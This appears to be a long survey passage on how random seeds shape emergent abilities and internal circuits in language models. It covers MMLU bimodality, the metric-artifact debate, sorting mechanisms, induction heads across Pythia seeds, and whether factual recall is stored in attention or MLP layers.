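MMLU is a benchmark of four-choice exam questions in many subjects. Pretraining dozens of language models would have been very expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started every run from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters. They put random weights in its final attention layer and its output head, which turns the model's internal state into words. Then they trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. The 2025 version used 20 runs per mixture, and the 2026 revision used 80.

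When practice questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to 0%. At 10%, the runs formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. When practice questions made up more than 20% of the data, every run scored at least 25%. The retrained models did not fully recover the original model's score of 39.5%.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the MMLU answers. The dip test rejected a single-peaked distribution for this loss (p < 0.001), and the losses formed more clusters than were visible in the accuracies. The distribution of pretraining loss had a single peak, so the low-scoring runs were not simply those in which training had failed altogether.

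The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B needed far fewer practice questions. When they made up 10% of the data, every run beat guessing, and the change from failure to success came between 0.01% and 0.5%. It is less clear whether these models also split into two groups. The 2025 version of the paper, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, describes a gradual transition, with some models following the answer format on only some of the questions. The 2026 revision describes two peaks in accuracy and several in the loss. Twenty runs of the larger model per mixture are probably too few to settle this.

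All these runs also shared their pretraining, so they show what happens when a model relearns its last steps from different random starts. Models pretrained separately could vary more, or in different ways.

### Are sudden abilities an artifact of the metric?

The two clusters bear on an older dispute about emergent abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that you can't predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models' performance.

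Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens. If errors are independent, the chance of a completely correct answer is

accuracy ≈ p^L.

For an answer of 40 tokens, raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the accuracy on the whole answer from about 1% to 67%, so a steady improvement on single tokens looks like a sudden new ability.

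Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the arithmetic of GPT-3 models. The sudden rise disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. A larger test set showed that even the small models got some answers completely right. More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified in earlier work on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics. One was exact string match, and the other gave credit for a multiple-choice question only if the model ranked the correct option first. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced a sudden "ability" on purpose. The error of image-reconstruction networks fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of images with an error below a chosen cutoff jumped. They did not claim that genuine emergence is impossible.

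MMLU is one of the main counterexamples to the claim that abilities seem to emerge suddenly only because the metrics are discontinuous. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) pretrained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. MMLU accuracy stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. They found the same threshold when they measured the probability of the correct answer, which is a continuous metric.

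It also appeared in the Brier score, though less obviously. For one question, this score is

Σ (y_j − p_j)²,

where p_j is the probability the model gives to option j, and y_j is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. The Brier score improved even before the threshold, but only toward 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving all four options a probability of 25%. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right. So a smooth curve can hide the start of a real ability, just as a harsh metric can exaggerate it. What Du and colleagues found is still a bend in the curve and not a jump, because performance rose gradually after the threshold.

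Recent work supports both sides. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which continuous measures made MMLU and four other benchmarks more than 80% predictable from models trained with 0.01% of the target computing power. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of metric explains some but not all reported sudden changes in behavior, and researchers still don't know which changes reflect a change of mechanism.

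Zhao and colleagues' results help reconcile the two sides. An average can improve smoothly with size because the share of successful seeds rises smoothly, even if no individual network is halfway to success. An accurate forecast of the average would then be little help in predicting whether the next training run will succeed. Pretraining loss may not help much either. Du and colleagues found that models with equal pretraining loss did about equally well on each task, whatever their size, but the Qwen runs split on MMLU even though their pretraining losses formed a single group.

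The split could be an artifact of exact-match scoring, since small differences between seeds in accuracy per token would become large differences in accuracy per answer. To check this for the arithmetic tasks, Zhao and colleagues took the lowest probability that a network gave to any correct token in each test sequence, and averaged it over the sequences. The networks often still formed two clusters. Together with the dip test on the MMLU loss, this is good evidence that exact-match scoring doesn't create the split by itself.

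These measures still describe only the output. A continuous internal quantity can produce two peaks in the output probabilities if the last steps of the computation magnify small differences. A single badly predicted token can also bring the lowest probability in a sequence close to zero.

### Having a skill and choosing a mechanism

In the MMLU experiment, a model that knows none of the subjects but always answers with one of the four options should get about 25%. The low cluster's scores near 0% strongly suggest that those models aren't giving valid answers, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the multiple-choice format. The split is therefore between models that have a skill and models that lack it, and isn't evidence of two different mechanisms for answering multiple-choice questions. The models in the upper cluster could use one mechanism or many.

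The length experiments are harder to classify. A network that counts perfectly to length 30 and fails at 60 has some way of counting. It might use a different mechanism from the networks that succeed, one that works only at lengths close to those in training. Or it might use the same mechanism but too imprecisely for long sequences. Accuracy and loss could be the same in either case.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to look inside networks from both clusters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that evidence for a new mechanism should include interventions, such as patching or removing components. For counting, they could find the components that a successful network needs at length 60 and check whether failing networks contain them. For MMLU, they could move the final attention layer and output head from a successful run into a failing one. If the answers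 became valid, the missing skill would lie in those parts.

Some evidence of this kind already exists for language models. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that some small Pythia models never learn to continue a repeated sequence, and that copying later attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint can make such skills appear early. These findings again concern whether a model has a skill, while the best evidence for a choice between mechanisms comes from networks that sort numbers.

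### Two ways to sort a list

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers. At each step, the network must find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote. One attention layer is enough for this. They kept the order of the training data fixed and changed only the initial weights.

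Gatmiry and colleagues compared networks that all sorted lists of 16, the training length, perfectly. When they removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell to almost zero. They call the first kind single-stage and the second kind two-stage. Since both kinds sort equally well at the training length, this is a difference in mechanism. The two-stage networks also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, while the single-stage ones did not, so the difference predicts which networks generalize.

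The reason seems to be the gaps between neighboring numbers. If a list contains K different numbers chosen from 1 to N, the average gap after sorting is

(N + 1) / (K + 1).

For numbers up to 256, this is about 15 in a list of 16, about 4 in a list of 64, and exactly 1 when the list contains every number. Single-stage networks spread their attention over several nearby candidates, and later layers apparently pick out the right one. This fails when the numbers are close together. It fails even for 16 consecutive numbers, but such a list is so rare in training that the networks' measured accuracy is still 100%.

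In two-stage networks, the first attention layer mainly handles small gaps and the second large ones. For gaps in between, the first layer seems to give the second an upper limit for the next number, which narrows the search. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by forcing each layer to attend to a wrong number. At large gaps, redirecting the second layer almost always changed the answer to that number, while redirecting the first layer's direct route to the output almost never did.

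Networks of the same kind still vary somewhat. At a gap of 1, many two-stage networks remained fully accurate without their second attention layer, but a minority did not. Classifying networks by their accuracy on whole lists obscures some of this variation, because a single wrong number makes the whole list count as wrong. A network that still chose 80% of the numbers correctly would sort fewer than 3% of 16-number lists correctly, if its errors were independent. The tight cluster near zero could therefore contain networks that rely on the second layer to different degrees. The cluster at 100% is more convincing, since those networks lose no accuracy without that layer. In a separate set of 40 networks, Gatmiry and colleagues counted 15 as two-stage based on accuracy on whole lists, and 17 based on accuracy on single numbers with a cutoff of 90%.

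As with the parentheses networks, the design strongly affects how often each mechanism appears. In one setting, 26 of 100 seeds produced the two-stage mechanism. All 100 did when the scale of the second layer's initial weights was increased from 0.01 to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was increased to 0.012. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger initial weights learns first, and that the second layer may never become useful if the first has already solved the task. The two-stage mechanism was more common with larger ranges of numbers and less common in wider networks, where the single-stage one appeared more often.

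Whether different seeds produce separate kinds of network can depend on the task, even among closely related tasks in the same architecture. When the network only had to find the smallest number in a list, there were again two kinds, but the single-stage networks generalized better. In a task about making change with coins, reliance on the second layer varied more continuously across seeds and predicted generalization less well.

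The sorting result may not explain the counting and addition failures. Sorting failed only in networks with one attention head per layer. Every network with two heads per layer sorted longer lists successfully, including those with only one layer. No addition network with one head succeeded at 40 digits, and many with two or more heads still failed.

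## Circuits in language models pretrained from different seeds

The sorting and arithmetic networks were small enough for researchers to train hundreds of them. Pretraining a language model costs far more, and developers rarely repeat it with only the seed changed. Much of the evidence about seeds and circuits in language models therefore comes from Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs to the family, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters). With the original run, this makes ten models per size, each with 154 saved checkpoints.

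All the models learned from the same collection of English documents, about 300 billion tokens. Each new seed changes both the initial weights and how the training code shuffles and packs the documents, so a difference between two runs could come from either.

### Similar scores and two outliers

Seeds of the same size reached similar accuracies on multiple-choice tests, but they often chose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often each seed agreed with the original run, using Cohen's kappa:

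κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 near training step 1,000 of 143,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on about 63% of the questions. The early peak probably doesn't reflect a shared skill, because the models were only beginning to do better than chance. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the models all started with the same wrong default answers.

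Van der Wal and colleagues looked for unusual runs by finding models whose final accuracy on any of four tests was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Only two of the 50 models qualified, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M parameters, and these were also the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss. The researchers then used statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread, to sort the checkpoints into five states. Ordinary runs went through the states in a fixed order. The two outliers skipped a usual transition and later returned to an earlier state, and they began to deviate long before their accuracy dropped.

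The outliers come from a different kind of training run, but this doesn't show that they use a different mechanism. Unstable training could have damaged the same circuits that the other eight models have. Researchers have to look at particular skills to find out.

### Finding the moment a skill appears

Baherwani and colleagues did this with all 50 models. In their copying task, the prompt contains a string that ends in 9, followed by the same string without the 9, and the model has to supply the missing token. They counted a skill as present if the model's most likely next token was correct, and as emerging at the earliest checkpoint where this was true.

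Baherwani and colleagues used binary search to find the first checkpoint that gives the right answer, repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint and keeping the half that must contain the change. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. It works only if a model that starts giving the right answer keeps giving it, which they confirmed. They estimated the moment of emergence as the midpoint between the first correct checkpoint and the one before it. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so "abrupt" here means within about 0.7% of the run.

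The models with 160M and 410M parameters learned to continue the repeated string in all ten seeds, but some seeds of the smaller models never did. The point in training at which models learned this varied widely between seeds, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

The same general pattern held for three other tasks. One was in-context repetition, where the model has to complete a word that appeared earlier in the text. For example, if the word was split into "atten" and "tion", the model has to predict "tion" when "atten" comes up again. Models usually do this with an induction circuit. A previous-token head marks each token with the one before it. An induction head in a later layer finds where the current token appeared before and copies the token that followed it. Even small models learned this early in training. Another was pattern completion, such as supplying the next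 number in a numbered list.

The hardest task was indirect object identification, in which the model should complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Most seeds often lacked this skill even at about the size of GPT-2 Small, the model in which researchers first mapped a circuit for it. A circuit study of a single small model may therefore depend on whether that seed learned the task.

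Whether a model shows a skill can also depend on the prompt. All ten 410M models solved the main copying example, but only seven solved every example when Baherwani and colleagues tried several. If the two papers number their seeds the same way, those seven include seed 4, one of the two outliers, so its unstable training did not prevent it from learning to copy.

### Patching attention into the previous checkpoint

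To find out what changes at the point of emergence, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint with the skill to the one just before it. A head's output is

SV,

where S contains its attention weights and V contains the information available at each position. They ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and replaced S in the earlier one with the later checkpoint's attention weights, S′. The head then computed S′V, while V and all the model's weights stayed as they were.

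They did this for one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much each raised the probability of the correct token. They left out heads whose only change was to attend more to the first token from every position, a common pattern with no clear connection to the task. Patching the top heads together, up to 16 at once, recovered most of the improvement between the two checkpoints, and patching more heads had a larger effect. No single head accounted for the new skill; copying, for example, needed both a previous-token head and one that attends to the token to be copied.

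The earlier checkpoint must already have been able to use the right information once attention supplied it, which is good evidence that learning where to attend was the main obstacle. The choice of 16 heads is less informative, because Baherwani and colleagues selected them using the same prompt they measured the effect on. In the original 410M model, the top 16 heads for two copying prompts shared ten heads. In seed 9 they shared only two, close to what a random choice would give.

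Some seeds seem to use much the same heads for every copying prompt, while others seem to use different heads for different prompts. But the patching was always between two checkpoints of the same run, so it doesn't show whether two seeds that can both copy use the same circuit.

### How the stopping time can create two clusters

Even if all seeds eventually learn exactly the same circuit, they can look like two kinds of model. Suppose each seed learns the circuit at a random step T, and all the runs stop at step t. The share of models that have the circuit is then

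F(t) = P(T ≤ t).

If the change is abrupt, almost every model either has the circuit or lacks it, so the scores will form two clusters unless F(t) is close to 0 or 1. This happens even when the learning time T has a smooth distribution with a single peak.

For example, suppose a seed that lacks the circuit has a 1% chance of learning it in every 1,000 steps. After 143,000 steps, about 24% of seeds would still lack it. Training for twice as long would reduce this to about 6%, and so would a larger model with a 2% chance per 1,000 steps. Longer training and larger models would therefore have a similar effect on the distribution of scores, and enough of either would make the lower cluster nearly disappear.

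Something like this happened with copying in the 160M and 410M models. The models learned to copy at different times, so stopping every run partway would have left some with the skill and some without it. By the end, all ten seeds at each size could solve the main example. Murty and colleagues' question-formation networks are a similar case, because earlier studies had stopped training before most of the improvement happened.

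Baherwani and colleagues argue that faster learning of attention patterns also explains why more seeds succeeded at larger model sizes in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where scores formed two peaks. This is plausible for tasks where the lower-scoring group lacks a skill, but it doesn't explain the six-layer question-formation networks well, because their lower-scoring group consistently followed a rule of its own and remained after 600,000 steps.

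The argument also assumes that every seed would learn the circuit with enough training. A 14M model that can't copy at step 143,000 might learn to by step 200,000, or it might never learn. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on their tests dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size below 410M, and dropped most in the smallest models. They link this to an earlier finding that small models can have too few internal dimensions for the number of words they must choose between. So longer training could leave the two clusters in place, or lower the scores of both.

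### Predictions that converge and diverge

A model's full predictions can change gradually even while individual skills appear abruptly. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five Pythia seeds gave to every possible next token. For two models with probabilities p and q, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

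KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)],

where the sum runs over all tokens s. It is zero if the models make identical predictions. They averaged it over pairs of seeds and 4,662 positions in ordinary text.

The models went through four phases. Until about step 16, they all gave nearly equal probabilities to every token. Between steps 16 and 256, they quickly became more alike as they learned how common each token is. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they began to use context and became less alike. After that, they slowly converged again, and larger models did so faster. The smallest models hardly converged in this last phase and ended up about as far apart as they had been before training.

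All the models kept getting better at predicting text, even while they were becoming less alike, so models trained from different seeds must have improved in different ways. By the end of training, they agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the". On rare tokens, they disagreed more than untrained models did.

The last phase began when induction heads formed. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may help stabilize training, but the shared timing is only weak evidence of a causal link.

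In these results, the average difference between seeds varies by degree with training time, model size and the type of word. As with Huang and colleagues' recurrent networks, an average distance doesn't show whether the seeds form groups. The 410M average may also overstate how much ordinary runs differ, because the five seeds included outlier seed 3, which is in four of the ten pairs.

### The same heads at similar times but in different places

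Trott tracked previous-token heads in models of four sizes, with nine seeds per size. In every model, attention to the previous token rose sharply at around step 1,000. The attention curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. These high correlations are limited evidence of similarity, because every curve starts low and ends high, and only a few of the 16 checkpoints came after step 1,000.

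*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) gives better evidence about timing because it used all 154 checkpoints of the nine 14M seeds. It looked for heads that help disambiguate nouns by attending to an earlier word that settles the meaning, such as "marinated" in "marinated lamb". In every seed, the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Individual heads like these can therefore form on a fairly fixed schedule, even though copying, which needs several heads to work together, appears at scattered times.

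The position of the heads was less consistent. The head that attended most to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Rivière and Trott call this bimodal, and Trott suggests that similar results for previous-token heads could reflect separate "attractors" in weight space.

Nine seeds spread over two neighboring layers are weak evidence for this, because a head can't form between layers. The two results are probably not independent. They come from the same models, and the clarifying word always came immediately before the noun, where a previous-token head would attend anyway. When Rivière and Trott changed the text to phrases like "friendly sort of lamb", one of the original 14M model's two key heads attended to "of" instead.

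These positions can be arbitrary even when the heads start out identical. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a 127M model three times with the same initial attention and MLP weights, so head positions could be compared directly across runs. They changed only the data order, the initial token embeddings and the way the text was split into tokens. The three runs formed induction heads in 12 different positions, and no two runs shared a position.

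The result changed when Fittschen and colleagues started with layers already trained on 100 million words of English. They replaced the embeddings with random ones and trained three times, as before. Induction heads now appeared in only four positions across the three runs, and three of those positions were the same in every run. The runs had kept the circuit from the earlier training instead of forming a new one.

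They also tested whether the circuit mattered more than its exact weights. After another 30 million words of training, models that started from the English-trained layers predicted text much better than models that started from random weights. Copying just the first layer and six heads of the induction circuit into a random model gave it 79% of this advantage, compared with 37% when six random heads were used instead. A circuit built by hand, with no trained weights copied, gave the full advantage. Models can therefore have induction heads in different places and still benefit from the same computation.

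*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes how an induction circuit can form in one position rather than another. In a transformer with three layers and one head in each, three pairs of heads could form the circuit. Which pair did so depended on the initial weights, but not only on which pair started out strongest. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to form only when both it and a particular one of the other two started out strong. The paper's explanation is that this other circuit held back the third. The outcomes are separate because there are only three pairs, but all three circuits do the same job.

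The four small models in *Embryology of a Language Model* also used different heads for induction, even though maps of their responses to tokens had the same large-scale layout. The overall shape of these maps is not very strong evidence of similarity, because a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation in the main model, so its map was bound to be long and thin. The models also shared a more specific pattern in how their heads specialized. In all four, the second most important direction of variation picked out the heads in each layer that belonged to the induction circuit.

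### Head similarity as a matter of degree

In a much larger comparison, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained small language models 50 times for each of many designs, and a model the size of GPT-2 Small five times. They compared heads by their attention patterns on the same 100 prompts. For each head in one model, they found the most similar head in the same layer of another model, and averaged this similarity over all the other models:

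stability = (1/(N−1)) · Σ (similarity to the best match in each other model),

where N is the number of models.

Attention heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer design, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Part of this dip could come from the measure, because middle-layer heads are also the least like other heads in their own layer, so a good match is harder to find by chance. A form of weight decay made heads more stable in the deeper models and had almost no effect on how well those models predicted text. The combined information passed from layer to layer was more stable than the heads that contributed to it.

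Bali and colleagues conclude that the universality of attention heads is "a matter of continuous degree". Their results support this for differences between layers and training methods, but not for differences between seeds. A head's stability is its average similarity to its best match in each of the other models, so a stability of 0.70 could mean a similarity of 0.70 in every model, or 1.0 in half of them and 0.4 in the other half. The second pattern would suggest two kinds of model. With 50 retrainings per design, the individual similarities could show whether there are separate peaks.

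### Several mechanisms within one model

These comparisons assume that each model has one circuit per task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested that assumption in GPT-2 Small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote several variants of each task, such as sentences with two or three people, searched for a separate circuit for each variant, and checked whether one variant's circuit also worked on another.

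Their measure was faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the correct answer that remains when everything outside the circuit is disrupted. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 means that the circuit does no better than a fully disrupted model. For each pair of variants, the circuits could carry over in both directions, in one, or in neither:

| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
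|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Remembering which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence that one model uses different mechanisms for variants of the same task, although some of the mismatches could come from errors in the circuit-finding method. When a circuit carries over in only one direction, one mechanism may contain the other, or the two may partly overlap. Repeated sequences were the only task where every pair carried over in both directions, which fits other evidence that induction is an unusually uniform mechanism.

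Differences between circuits could also be gradual within a model. Rai and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter model about objects at eight positions in a list. Circuits for neighboring positions shared 60–76% of their combined connections, while those for the first and eighth shared 41%. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth.

Rai and colleagues' results complicate comparisons between seeds, though they did not compare seeds themselves. Models trained from two seeds could contain the same mechanisms but use them for different prompts. The models would then look like two different kinds on a single prompt, but nearly identical when results are averaged over many prompts. A hybrid can therefore switch between mechanisms from one input to the next, as well as combine them on a single input.

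### Models above 410 million parameters

No published study seems to compare circuits across pretraining seeds in models with more than 410 million parameters. Among the closest studies, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares induction circuits in models with about a billion parameters, but they come from different families, with different designs and training data. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) uses three seeds at 3 billion parameters but reports only their performance scores. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal and colleagues mention ten seeds of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but the model's developers had not released the checkpoints when the paper appeared.

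The trends up to 410 million parameters suggest that larger models should differ less on simple skills, because they learn these earlier and more reliably. Harder skills could still split large models into those that have learned them and those that have not. Scores do still vary at larger sizes. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed.

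## Factual recall: how much is stored in attention and how much in MLP layers

An induction circuit copies its answer from earlier in the text, but the word that completes "The capital of France is" isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from the model's weights. Attention has to pick out the subject, "France", and the relation, "capital", but the answer for that pair could be stored in attention layers, MLP layers, or both. If networks can divide facts between the two in any proportion, factual recall is a natural place to look for a continuum across seeds.

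### A memory built from sums

A simple model of storage is the associative memory. Each input x has a key vector e_x, and its answer f(x) has a value vector u_f(x). The memory is a single matrix, the sum of the products of each value with its key:

W = Σ u_f(x) e_xᵀ.

To retrieve a fact, we multiply W by the key and compare the result with each value vector, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding.

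Suppose France has the key (1, 0) and Japan (0.6, 0.8), while Paris has the value (1, 0) and Tokyo (0, 1). The matrix W then has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying W by France's key gives (1, 0.6), or scores of 1 for Paris and 0.6 for Tokyo. Multiplying it by Japan's key gives (0.6, 1), so Tokyo scores higher. The 0.6 in each result is interference from the other fact, equal to the dot product of the two keys. As the number of facts grows, their combined interference can give a wrong answer the highest score.

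Keys at right angles don't interfere, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d of them. Random keys overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03 when d is 1,000. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that allowing this overlap lets a d × d matrix store nearly d² facts, as long as no two inputs share an answer. An MLP with m hidden neurons can store nearly m × d facts. In their construction, the hidden layer in effect raises the overlaps to a power. Squaring would cut the interference in the example from 0.6 to 0.36 and leave the correct score at 1.

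### Two places for the same facts

Nichani and colleagues then studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer. Each prompt contains a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens. With S subjects and R relations, there are S × R facts. No two relations share an answer. D is the largest number of possible answers for any one relation.

A transformer can get every fact right in two ways. In the first, the attention heads' value and output matrices store the facts. They turn "France" into the sum of the vectors for all the answers about France, such as Paris and the euro, and "capital" into the sum of the vectors for all capitals. Paris is the only answer in both sums, so it scores about 2 and the others score at most about 1. In the second, attention passes on the sum of the vectors for "France" and "capital", and the MLP stores a separate entry for each such pair.

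Each method works if the network is large enough. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the main conditions are:

| Quantity | Attention holds all the facts | MLP holds all the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads × dimensions per head | at least S + R | at least S + R |
| Embedding dimension d | at least the larger of R and D | can be very small |
| MLP width m × d | no MLP needed | at least S × R |

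The first condition is the same for both because attention always has to find the subject and the relation. The MLP must also have at least as many hidden neurons as there are facts sharing any one answer.

To test the trade-off, Nichani and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on 1,024 facts, built from 32 subjects and 32 relations. Accuracy stayed near 100% when they shrank the MLP and enlarged attention, or did the reverse, until attention became too small. Across a wide range of network shapes, the number of facts a network could learn grew in proportion to its total number of weights. They take this as evidence that a network can store facts in attention and the MLP at once.

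### From possible solutions to trained networks

Intermediate solutions exist here because, as explained earlier, one mechanism can gradually replace another in a network with enough capacity. If attention and the MLP each give the correct answer the highest score, so does any weighted average of their scores. The MLP takes attention's output as input, so its weights may have to change as the balance shifts. A network could also store each fact in only one of the two places. With 1,024 facts, attention's share could then change in steps of about 0.1 percentage points, which is practically a continuum.

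Neither this nor the trade-off experiment shows what split between attention and MLP layers training produces. The experiment varied the sizes of the layers and measured only accuracy, and a network with plenty of room in both places could score 100% with any split. Nichani and colleagues analyzed training, but in a simplified network without an MLP and from one fixed starting point, so neither where facts were stored nor the seed could vary.

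In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) analyzed when three steps of gradient descent, with random keys and a limited number of examples, can train a network to recall facts. In their task, a marker identifies one token in a sequence, and the network must give that token's answer. With short sequences, training could succeed in a network barely large enough to hold the facts. Long sequences added noise, so training needed more examples or more weights to succeed.

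Learning facts may take far more weights than storing them. To store V facts, the number of weights has to grow in proportion to V. Vural and colleagues found that in attention-only networks with sequences about as long as V, it had to grow roughly as V² for training to work. A larger training set reduced this to about V^1.4, and further training also helped. A network can therefore be large enough to store the facts and still fail to learn them. These experiments couldn't measure how facts are split between attention and the MLP, because one design had no MLP and the other had no value matrix in its attention layer, so only the MLP could store the facts.

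In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) froze an MLP that already stored a set of facts and trained a one-layer transformer around it. They then replaced the MLP with one that stored different facts. If the network gives the new answers without further training, it must be using attention only to look up facts in the MLP, whereas if it keeps giving the old answers, it has stored them outside the MLP.

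To make networks pass this test reliably, Garcia and colleagues had to remove the path by which attention's output bypasses the MLP, and freeze attention's value and output matrices. When they dropped the swap and required correct answers only on the original facts, networks with equally large MLPs handled roughly two to eight times as many facts. They suggest that attention was helping to store the facts. Training thus seems to use attention for storage when possible, even with a working MLP available. In ordinary training, however, both parts learn together, so the split could differ. The capacity measurements also used only one seed.

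*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) reports a smaller contribution from attention. Transformers whose attention patterns came from frozen random weights stored 2.25 bits per parameter, compared with 2.98 for fully trained ones. The paper concludes that MLPs do most of the memorizing and that attention adds to it. But some of the gain could come from attention passing better information to the MLPs without storing facts itself.

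### What researchers have found in pretrained models

Early work suggested that facts are stored in the MLP layers. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons in BERT that express particular facts, and found that their activity rose with the expression of those facts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the same method to 20 prompts in another language model and found many of the same neurons for nearly every prompt, whatever the fact. Switching off the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. The paper concludes that these neurons direct the flow of information and that the facts arrive through attention, but leaves open whether this is also true of BERT.

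Facts that arrive through attention may still come from an MLP. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes earlier work by Meng, Geva and their colleagues that supports this. In that work, early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token, before the model processes the relation. Later attention heads then extract the requested fact.

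At least one attention head seems to store some facts itself. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied five models, most closely GPT-2 Small, using 225 prompts about the capitals of 15 countries. Two heads moved the country's name to the end of the prompt, and a later MLP layer pushed the model toward the capital. But one of these heads could also produce some capitals from the country's initial embedding, which no MLP had yet processed. The same model seems to use both a head and an MLP to get from a country to its capital. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023), which studied GPT-2 and Llama-7B, also concludes that both attention and MLP layers store knowledge.

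Chughtai and colleagues looked at how such contributions combine. They worked mainly with one model, Pythia-2.8B, and briefly checked GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", they measured how much each part of the model directly raised the score of each possible answer. They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise answers connected with it, such as Italy and Rome.
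- Relation heads attend to "country" and raise many countries, without favoring the right one.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
- MLP layers at the end of the prompt raise many countries by similar amounts.

Most of these contributions are unreliable alone, but they all raise the score of "Italy", so it ranks highest. In the attention-only method of Nichani and colleagues, "Paris" similarly ranks highest because it is in both sums. The parts don't coordinate closely. For example, one subject head still raises the score of "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country.

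In an additive mechanism, a stronger contribution from one part can offset a weaker one from another, so networks trained with different seeds could plausibly differ by degree. But the measurements show what each part writes at the end of the prompt, and a subject head may be passing on what an early MLP retrieved. Adding up the heads' contributions therefore doesn't give the share of facts stored in attention.

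The largest comparison, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), covers 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Choe, Cho and colleagues disrupted the subject of each prompt, then restored the output of one layer at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. At the subject's last token, early MLP layers had the larger effect in most GPT and Llama models, while early attention layers had a large effect in Qwen models. DeepSeek models built on Qwen resembled Qwen, and the one built on Llama resembled Llama. This suggests the pattern comes from pretraining and survives later training.

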